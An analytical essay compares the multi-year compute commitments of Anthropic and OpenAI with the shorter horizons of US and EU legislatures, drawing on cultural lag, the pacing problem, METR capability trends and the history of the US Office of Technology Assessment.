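# Planning Horizons of AI Developers and Their Regulators

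## The claim and how it can be tested

A planning horizon is how far into the future an organisation forecasts, budgets or binds itself by contract or law. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, buy computing power ("compute") under multi-year contracts. The legislatures that could regulate them work on shorter timescales. Elections are held every two years for the US House of Representatives, normally every four for the German Bundestag, and every five for the European Parliament.

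This mismatch underlies a familiar argument about why regulation trails the industry. In its strongest form, the argument is that developers who order data centres several years ahead have a rough idea of how large their future models will be, and prepare for them. A legislator who must win re-election in two years gains little by preventing a harm that may arrive in six, and faces any drawbacks of prevention immediately. So the legislator waits until the harm is visible. Drafting and negotiating take more years, and by the time a duty binds anyone, the developers have moved on to other systems. On this account, the delay results from election cycles and the time it takes to make law, even if nobody is lazy or corrupt.

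A gap of this kind is usually called "structural", meaning that it would persist even with competent, well-funded lawmakers in office. Plenty of delay has other causes, such as a committee's lack of technical staff or a lobbying campaign that stalls a bill. The remedy depends on the cause, since a legislature can hire staff, but a gap that comes from the electoral calendar would call for something like longer terms or standing agencies with power to write rules.

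### Horizon, speed and knowledge

The argument conflates planning horizon, response time and information advantage, which can vary independently. Response time is the period from the first documented warning about a technology until the first binding duty takes effect. Information advantage is what one side knows about the technology and the other does not, such as the results of a company's unpublished safety tests.

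March 2020 shows how far they can come apart. The US president declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March, and two weeks later he signed a relief package of about $2 trillion that Congress had passed in the meantime. Every member of the House was seven months from an election, and few knew much about viruses. They had a short horizon and poor information, and they moved fast. (Warnings that the country was unprepared for a pandemic were years older, so the answer also depends on where the clock starts. That difficulty comes back below.)

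### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn named the general idea "cultural lag" in 1922. He argued that machines and other material conditions change first, and that the customs and laws people use to adapt to them change later, sometimes by decades. His worked example was the industrial accident. Under the common law, an injured American worker had to sue and prove negligence, and the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless, or had been injured through a fellow worker's mistake. Ogburn judged that sometime between 1850 and 1870 industry had become dangerous enough to need automatic compensation. Most industrial states did not have compensation laws until about 1915, roughly half a century later.

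Ignorance does not explain those years, because Germany had run a compensation scheme since 1884. Ogburn pointed to other obstacles: most state legislatures met only every two years, for short sessions, and the workers who needed the change were only one class in a society that had to approve it as a whole. The legislative calendar was therefore one part of the explanation from the beginning.

The weak point is deciding when a lag begins. Ogburn had no early accident statistics, so he inferred his starting date from evidence such as employment figures, railway mileage and coal output. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how his idea fared, reports that critics attacked the idea as subjective, and that it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides. This seems right, since people who think a reform is overdue will see a lag where its opponents see none.

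In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty of controlling technology as a problem of knowledge rather than speed. While a technology is young, people could control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Others now call this the Collingridge dilemma. It does not depend on elections, so a government with fifty-year terms would face it too. Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer many small units to a few very large ones, and make choices that they could later correct, rather than to legislate faster.

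*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, checks the dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it less disabling in practice than it sounds. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone began cleaning them up, "but control does catch up". Regulators did best where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with exhaust gases, and where engineers could build precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation and nuclear power. The article lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hard cases, a description that fits general-purpose AI much better than it fits cars.

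The American legal scholar Gary Marchant is a main source for the term "pacing problem", the claim that technology changes faster than law can, so the gap between them keeps widening. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that as a result, obsolete frameworks still govern some problems, while others escape meaningful oversight. The Delaney Clause is a good example of an obsolete framework. Congress passed it in 1958 to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, on the assumption that carcinogens were rare. Scientists later came to think that at least half of all chemicals might cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts refused to let them, and Congress did not update the statute until 1996.

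The clause also makes it harder to describe legislators as simply short-sighted. A statute binds until someone repeals it, so in one sense Congress had committed itself for 38 years, longer than any compute contract, although it based that commitment on a short-term forecast.

Much of Marchant's evidence consists of anecdotes of this sort and statements by specialists that the law has fallen behind in their own field. This evidence establishes a widespread impression and some real failures, but it does not measure whether the gap is widening. Still, the stronger reading has persisted. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines the pacing problem as a "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up, which assumes what needs to be shown.

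The version of the claim now before governments is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. The report says that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. AI systems can therefore change while lawmakers are still negotiating a law to regulate them. For example, developers may improve a model in ways that a legal threshold based on training compute does not capture.

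Pace is only one of ten challenges on their list, and several of the others would remain however fast parliaments acted. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models scored in internal tests, and much of this never leaves the company. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Researchers inside and outside the companies cannot reliably tell from pre-release tests how a model will behave after release. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma. A legislature with ten-year terms would still face it without access to the companies' test results.

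### Four problems under one phrase

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, had already objected to the whole image of a race. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, noted that it treats law and technology as two things at measurable stages of progress, and that the people who use it rarely explain why that makes sense. Most inventions cause no legal trouble at all (her example is the electric can opener). The ones that do are those that make new kinds of conduct possible, and she sorted the trouble into four types:

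- **A need for special laws.** A technology may call for a new ban, limit or subsidy, as when railways brought new dangers to workers and local communities.
- **Uncertainty.** Nobody can say how an existing rule applies. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee disputed their frozen embryos, one court treated the embryos as children, a second gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court held that they were neither persons nor property.
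- **Bad targeting.** A rule catches too much or too little. American disability law protected people with an existing impairment, but perhaps not people whom a genetic test had shown to be at risk of one.
- **Obsolescence.** The premise behind a rule no longer holds, as with the Delaney Clause.

The need for special laws matters most to the claim about planning horizons, because new binding duties on AI developers normally have to come from a legislature or an agency it has empowered. Bad targeting and obsolescence matter once a rule exists, because they affect how soon lawmakers repair it. Uncertainty matters least, because courts settle much of it at a pace that depends on litigation rather than the next election.

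Some lawyers think the courts could handle most of the rest as well. Dickinson (2026) argues that technology-specific laws entrench incumbents, suppress experimentation and displace sound general principles, and that the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, holds the most powerful tools for governing technological change. Fairfield likewise writes in *Runaway Technology*, "Law can keep up." If they are right, a late statute may do no harm, and having no statute may be better. Ogburn's accident figures are evidence against relying on the common law in general. Judges and legislators did modify the common law of negligence, yet in the first decade of the twentieth century insurers in New York were still paying out on only about one reported injury in eight. But the objection does show that dates alone can measure delay without establishing whether it did harm.

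### Two legislative calendars

In the United States each Congress lasts two years, from 3 January of one odd-numbered year to 3 January of the next. All 435 House seats and about a third of Senate seats come up for election in that time. A member introduces a bill, and the leadership refers it to a committee, where most bills stop. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and in the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign or veto it.

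Any bill that has not passed by the end of the two-year Congress dies. Its sponsors may reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it starts over, possibly under a different committee chair and majority. A statute may also leave the details to an agency, which must then usually publish a draft rule, take public comments and defend the final version in court. This delays the first legal duty, but it can speed up later changes because the agency can amend its own rule without a new statute.

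The European Parliament sits for five-year terms. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law, and it normally consults the public and publishes an impact assessment first. The proposal goes to the Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Each settles its own position, and negotiators from the three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The Parliament and the Council must both approve the result. The first round, in which most laws are now settled, has no deadline.

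An election interrupts this less than it does in Washington. Unfinished work in the Parliament formally lapses, but positions that the full chamber has voted on stand, and the new Parliament can resume the rest. The Commission's proposal stays alive unless the Commission withdraws it. So if election calendars by themselves cause delay, the effect ought to be sharper in the United States, where the clock resets every two years, than in the EU. (Some legislatures have assigned long and short terms by lottery, which allows a more direct check on what elections do to lawmakers.)

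### Five dates

For each law, five dates make the claim testable.

| Date | What counts | What a long wait before it may point to |
|---|---|---|
| First documented warning | A public document in which an official body or recognised expert names the risk | (the clock starts here) |
| First formal proposal | A bill or Commission proposal before the legislature | Missing knowledge, or reluctance to act on it |
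| Adoption | Final approval of the text | Bargaining, lobbying, sessions lost to elections |
| First binding duty | The day on which someone must comply | Transition periods, agency rules not yet written |
| First major revision | A change in who must do what | Difficulty in correcting the law |

Response time runs from the warning to the first binding duty. Where the delays occur in that period matters more than its total length. Bills that die at the end of a term, or that leaders shelve as an election approaches, support the electoral explanation. A long wait between adoption and the first duty usually does not, because lawmakers chose that interval, often to give companies time to prepare. The delay between warning and proposal is the hardest to interpret, because officials may not have understood the risk, or may have understood it but expected no electoral benefit from acting. Only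 records of what they knew at the time can distinguish these explanations.

The date of the warning is also the easiest to abuse, because somebody has nearly always warned of something, and a vague enough warning will make any legislature look slow. The document used to date the warning therefore has to name the risk that the law later addressed. This rule does not remove the subjectivity that Ogburn's critics complained of, but it lets readers see the choice and dispute it.

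The standard for what stops the clock should be strict. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes similar intervals for robots that run on general AI models: the time until their effects become reliably visible, the time until institutions respond, and the time until help reaches the workers and regions affected. A formal regulatory review or a funded programme can stop Liu's clock, but public statements and preliminary consultations do not. The five-date test is stricter and accepts only a duty in force. Liu also warns that a government can respond quickly to the part of a problem it sees while most of the problem goes unreported. For the same reason, the five-date test should not count an early duty that covers very little as a fast response.

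Advisory offices need a different test because they make no law. Some carry out technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, usually for a legislature. Others do horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter to government later. Either kind of office can plan far ahead and still have no influence. The test is whether its work reached decision-makers in time for a particular decision. Applying it requires identifying the decision, the date the study arrived, and some sign that the decision-makers used it.

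## How far ahead OpenAI and Anthropic plan

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. US securities rules require such companies to disclose their long-term payment obligations, so outsiders can now examine Anthropic's contracts much more closely than OpenAI's.

The first version of Anthropic's prospectus left the total of its commitments blank. An amendment on 2 November put it at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate.

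Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, about $70 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest, roughly half the total, falls due between 2031 and 2045. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) also reports that $213.8 billion of the total belongs to agreements that can already be terminated or that start only if certain conditions are met, such as a supplier finding financing, securing a site or getting a regulator's approval. Only about $4.3 billion of that money falls due in the first twelve months, so the near-term commitments are firmer than the later ones.

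### What Anthropic has signed

The firmest contracts are with three cloud companies. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. Anthropic can also drop any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

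The Amazon agreement is the longest of the three and ends in April 2036. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, with nearly 1 gigawatt arriving by the end of 2026. The deal covers several generations of Amazon's own AI chips and gives Anthropic an option to buy later ones. Anthropic has therefore committed to a supplier for ten years without knowing what hardware it will use for much of that time.

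In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) also announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, Google's AI chips, starting in 2027. Broadcom told investors that about 3.5 gigawatts of this would come through Broadcom. It added that how much of the capacity Anthropic uses depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success", as CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity* noted. Anthropic's announcement did not stress this condition. The 2031 date in Broadcom's filing belongs to a separate deal to supply Google with components. Anthropic's prospectus does, however, describe TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. The company leaves that sum out of the $895 billion because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms.

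Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX is much less firm than its 2029 end date suggests. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and rents out part of its computing capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice, according to a May 2026 SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that by October the fee had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, for a total of up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, but after those dates either can leave on 90 days' notice.

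Anthropic is therefore committed only until around the end of May 2027. It expects the full fee to start in December, and six months of that fee comes to at most $19 billion, a small fraction of the headline sum. SpaceX can also end the agreement. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told the securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity. Anthropic could therefore lose a large block of compute at three months' notice, much less time than Congress normally takes to pass a law.

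### Why developers commit early

A developer that wants more computing power in 2028 must decide well before then. Chipmakers need months to produce and package an AI chip, and customers reserve factory capacity well before production starts. A large data centre often takes one to two years to build. Electricity can take longest to secure. *Queued Up* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024) found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Suppliers took between 80 and 210 weeks to deliver large transformers in 2024, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

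AI developers also sign long contracts because data centre companies often borrow to build, and lenders want to see a customer who has promised to pay. Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing to acquire chips and develop sites.

Anthropic is also starting to lease infrastructure more directly, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners will find the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic will lease computing equipment from them for about $125 billion over five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The terms of Anthropic's recent contracts range from one year to twenty.

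Spending more can shorten these lead times. xAI said it built the first phase of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024, helped by an existing factory building and mobile gas turbines. Few sites come with an empty factory, but the case suggests that some of the delay is a matter of cost.

Anthropic's third-quarter results show the cost of planning too little. The company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it says currently costs significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. These purchases, together with some non-cash charges, turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

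Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If Anthropic orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said the company therefore plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

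This matters for how to read the $895 billion. If Anthropic still works this way, the contracts are closer to what it thinks it could afford in a bad year than to what it expects to need, and having to buy extra compute at short notice is what one would expect when growth goes well. A regulator who treated the contracts as the company's forecast of AI progress would probably guess too low. (Amodei made the remark before Anthropic signed most of the current contracts, so the policy may have changed.)

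Anthropic's customers have committed far less in return. Most can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly one eightieth of the obligations it has since disclosed. It has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums, which would shift some of the risk to them.

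### OpenAI's moving target

OpenAI's figures are larger and much less settled. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 the company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026) reported that this plan depended on projected revenue of $280 billion a year by 2030, more than twenty times the $13 billion it reported for 2025.

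The drop from $1.4 trillion is more than half, but the two figures cover different periods, so the reset may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. If the original spending were spread evenly, five-eighths of it, or $875 billion, would fall within the shorter period, and the cut would be closer to a third. Data centres open in stages, so the original plan probably put more of the money in the later years, which would make the cut smaller still.

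The February projection did not last long either. In July 2026 OpenAI raised it to $750 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). An investor presentation from the same month gave a higher figure, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The two figures may not count the same things, but both are well above February's.

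Bernstein, an investment research firm, added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements and estimated that the company would spend about $614 billion through 2030, with spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the estimate, lists about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, mostly on terms of five to eight years. Bernstein assumed that every project would open on schedule. Delays or cancellations would lower the total, because OpenAI generally starts paying when capacity arrives.

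A company that plans five or eight years ahead can also be badly wrong about the next twelve months. The Information reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) that by December 2026 OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion in cash that year, far above forecasts.

### Research targets and model releases

In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman warned that the company might fail completely. In September 2026 OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

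OpenAI chose both the goal and the test, so "met" needs explaining. In *The jagged frontier*, a follow-up published that November, the company estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. "Intern" seems a fair word for agents that are excellent at some jobs and unreliable at others, though they are still a long way from a researcher who can run a project.

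The passages of Anthropic's prospectus that commentators have highlighted contain no such calendar, but the company appears to expect something similar. In the November amendment, Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

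The companies' products change every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-6 Astra was out by September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. At that rate, dozens of models would be released during Anthropic's ten-year contract with Amazon.

The commitments differ most in what happens if a company changes its mind:

| Kind | Commitment | Dates | Size | Way out |
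|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding contract | Anthropic with Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0bn | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to repair |
| Binding contract | Anthropic with Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3bn | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to repair |
| Binding contract | Anthropic with Microsoft | November 2026 to June 2033 | At least $44.9bn | A serious breach by Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered |
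| Binding for months, then cancellable | Anthropic with SpaceX | May 2026 into 2029 | Up to $120.5bn | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
| Contract with an open price | Anthropic's later TPU capacity | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Estimated $125bn to $150bn | Payments vary with delivery, pricing and conditions on deployment |
| Contracts with mostly private terms | OpenAI with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon | Mostly five to eight years | About $300bn, $250bn and $138bn | Little public detail |
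| Investor target | OpenAI's total compute spending | Through 2030 | $600bn in February 2026; $750bn or $856bn in July | OpenAI can revise it at any time |
| Stated ambition | OpenAI's automated research intern | September 2026 | None given | No penalty; OpenAI says it succeeded |
| Stated ambition | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None given | No penalty |

Only the commitments in the first three rows clearly bind a company for longer than the European Parliament's five-year term. Even these leave Anthropic free to decide what to train with the computing power it must pay for.

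### What can happen in one Congress

The next US Congress sits from January 2027 to January 2029. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, give a rough idea of how much AI could change in that time. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software. A model's task time horizon, which is unrelated to planning horizons, is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

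If the length of tasks that models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in the 24 months of a Congress, growing roughly 100-fold. A model that handled 27-hour tasks at the start would be followed, by the end, by one that handled tasks of about 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

- With a doubling every 4.6 months, one month slower than METR's figure, the rise over 24 months would be about 37-fold.
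- With a doubling every seven months, METR's estimate in March 2025 for the previous six years, it would be about elevenfold.
- METR's own endpoints, about one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026, imply a doubling roughly every 4.2 months and a rise of about fiftyfold. METR did not use the same tasks for both, so this is only a rough check.

A hundredfold rise in task length also does not mean a hundredfold rise in usefulness or danger. A model that fails half the time on year-long projects needs a lot of supervision, and plenty of valuable work does not resemble METR's tasks. The trend depends on developers continuing to increase their spending on compute and research, which is one reason their contracts matter.

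The same arithmetic applies to the developers. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is about 16 months after METR's November 2026 report. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they would by then complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half months. If it doubles every seven months, they would complete half of the tasks that take a little over three weeks. OpenAI can't be sure whether it will get the faster rate, which could plausibly produce an automated researcher, or the slower one, which seems more likely to produce a better intern.

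A developer signing a contract for 2028 knows roughly how many chips it will have, but much less about what its models will be able to do with them. Its information advantage over legislators is a matter of months, and it fades quickly towards the end of an eight- or ten-year contract. Over a five-year parliamentary term, METR's trend would give more than sixteen doublings, a factor of about 100,000. That figure is not a sound basis for planning, and the companies are unlikely to use it as one.

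### Do companies really plan long?

A large literature also criticizes companies as short-sighted, which counts against the claim that industry looks further ahead than government. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. About 80% of those surveyed said that if earnings looked likely to miss their target near the end of a quarter, they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. To keep earnings smooth, 78% would sacrifice some long-term value, though most of these said the sacrifice would be small.

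The executives were answering hypothetical questions, which is a weakness of the survey. But they had little reason to exaggerate behaviour that makes them look bad, so the survey may well understate the problem.

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for each type and stage of cancer. To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes much more time when the patients would have survived for years anyway. Where the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer trials. This pattern was weaker among publicly funded trials and for blood cancers, where regulators had long accepted quicker measures, such as blood counts, in place of survival. The economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer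 in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

Impatient managers are only one possible reason companies prefer shorter drug trials. Companies usually patent a drug before trials begin, and the patent normally lasts twenty years from filing. A longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales, so even a perfectly patient company would prefer a shorter one. If this is the reason, the law has shortened the industry's planning horizon, which doesn't fit well with the view that firms are far-sighted and legislators short-sighted.

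Some economists doubt that short-termism does much damage. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Steven Kaplan (2018) points out that critics have accused companies of it since around 1980, and that if they were right, corporate profits should have suffered by now, but they have not. This is a fair objection to the strongest version of the claim, but it is weaker against Budish and colleagues, who argue that the benefits companies passed up would have gone largely to patients.

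This is consistent with Anthropic's contracts. Computing capacity can start earning money in the month it arrives, so a ten-year contract for it can bring a series of fairly quick returns. The cancer study concerns work whose return comes late or goes to someone else. The closest equivalents in AI are probably projects such as following users for years to see how the systems affect them, or studying failures that only much more capable models would have. A company could underfund both kinds of research even if it signed leases to 2045.

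### Founder control at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders have tried to protect the company from some of these pressures. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two further protections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company that the seven co-founders set up holds 50.1% of the vote through a single special share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the shares began trading, kept both arrangements.

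This should weaken the pressure that Graham and colleagues describe. The executives in their study feared the stock market's reaction to a missed target because unhappy shareholders might replace the management. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot do that, so the company keeps some of the freedom of a private one. There is some evidence that this freedom is worth having. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched American listed companies with similar private ones and found that the listed firms invested less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings.

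Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. He notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, which would gain real control only after enough founders had left. Entrenched founders can plan decades ahead, but they can also pursue a bad plan for that long because no election will remove them.

Other pressures remain, some of them from the long contracts. With about $70 billion due within a year and customers who can leave at any time, Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing through December 2030, but Zinner notes that access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets so far. If it slowed down for a year to study a safety problem, it could lose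 some of that money just when it needed it.

The founders' votes do not reduce the pressure from competitors either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will adopt the rest of "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter about the speed of frontier development, only if the whole industry does. On this reading, Anthropic thinks it cannot slow down alone, even with a ten-year supply contract and founders whom shareholders cannot remove.

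## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995, and the efforts to replace it

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to have its own experts study how new technologies might affect the country. OTA opened in 1974, and Congress stopped funding it in 1995. If regulators trail developers mainly because legislators know too little, OTA should have narrowed the gap, and Congress should have missed it badly afterwards.

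### Dependence on the executive branch

The case for the office began with complaints that Congress was at a disadvantage because it lacked independent expertise. In the early 1960s it was voting fast-growing sums for space and defence research, and most of the experts who could explain the programmes worked for the president or hoped to receive the money. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska said in 1963 that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its budget. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by Congress's in-house research department, the Congressional Research Service, collects such complaints from both parties. In 1972 Representative Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, was still telling the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

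Concern about the environment was a second motive for creating OTA. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, wanted Congress to learn about a technology's harmful side effects before it spread, and he introduced his first bill to do this in 1967. Industry critics called the idea "technology arrestment". The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee in 1970 that the job was "conceptually impossible" because nobody can trace all the effects of a technology even in hindsight. He argued that Congress should make polluters pay a fee instead. Ruff anticipated Collingridge by ten years, and OTA never really answered his objection. OTA's best-known successes came from judging technologies that already existed or that somebody had formally proposed, which is much easier than forecasting.

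Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, doubts that the bill creating the office would have passed without the quarrel between the legislative and executive branches. The draft let the president appoint four members of the office's governing board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, calculated that the president would in effect control seven of its eleven seats, and persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress instead. The House then approved the bill by 256 votes to 118, with Republicans almost evenly divided, and President Nixon signed it in October 1972. The Act directed the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

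### Early warning gives way to requests

The board's first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, wanted a study of generic drugs to settle a dispute before his Senate subcommittee. OTA had planned to consult its advisory council of outside experts before choosing topics, but the council was not due to meet for another month, and the board went ahead without it. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975. Kunkle argues that this kind of board control turned OTA from an early-warning system into a service that answered committees' questions.

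Russell Peterson, the second director, tried to reverse this. He asked more than 5,000 outsiders what OTA should study and drew up a list of large, long-range subjects such as water supply, food supply and population growth. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah objected to the population study, and Peterson resigned in early 1979 after less than a year and a half, according to *Science and Congress* in The New Atlantis. Peterson did stop board members from placing their own aides on the staff, a practice that had caused a scandal in 1977, when a Republican board member quit and accused Kennedy of running OTA as a "one-man operation".

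John Gibbons, a physicist who directed the office from 1979 to 1993, went back to asking committees each year what they needed. OTA's reputation rose under him, but from then on the office looked about as far ahead as committee chairs wanted.

### How a study worked

There was no fixed method, but most studies went through the same stages:

1. A committee chair asked for a study, normally with the agreement of the committee's senior member from the other party. (OTA staff sometimes suggested the idea informally first.)
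2. The Technology Assessment Board, made up of six senators and six representatives and split evenly between the parties, approved or refused the request.
3. A small staff team gathered evidence, hired contractors for specialist work, and assembled an advisory panel of people who disagreed. For a 1993 study of drug companies' research costs, the panel included economists, activists and company officials.
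4. Outside reviewers criticised the draft.
5. The team published its findings with a set of policy options and the likely consequences of each. It did not recommend one.
6. Staff briefed committees, testified at hearings and wrote one-page summaries. One representative asked if those could be double-spaced.

OTA's staff wrote the reports with advice from a panel, so nobody had to negotiate a consensus. Offering policy options kept OTA on good terms with both parties, although one leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead.

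A typical OTA study took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars. Congress gave the office $2 million for 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995 (about $33.4 million in 2019 prices). From 1985 Congress capped the office's staff at 143 employees. Reported staffing reached 210 in 1993, but that figure may include contractors. OTA produced about 750 publications in all, including a few hundred book-length assessments as well as background papers and workshop proceedings. European parliaments began setting up offices partly modeled on it.

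### The missile defence paper, 1984

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way of stopping nuclear missiles in flight. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, which its critics called Star Wars. OTA hired the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, to examine one part of the idea, the use of lasers and other beam weapons in space. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was so remote that neither the public nor the government should rely on it.

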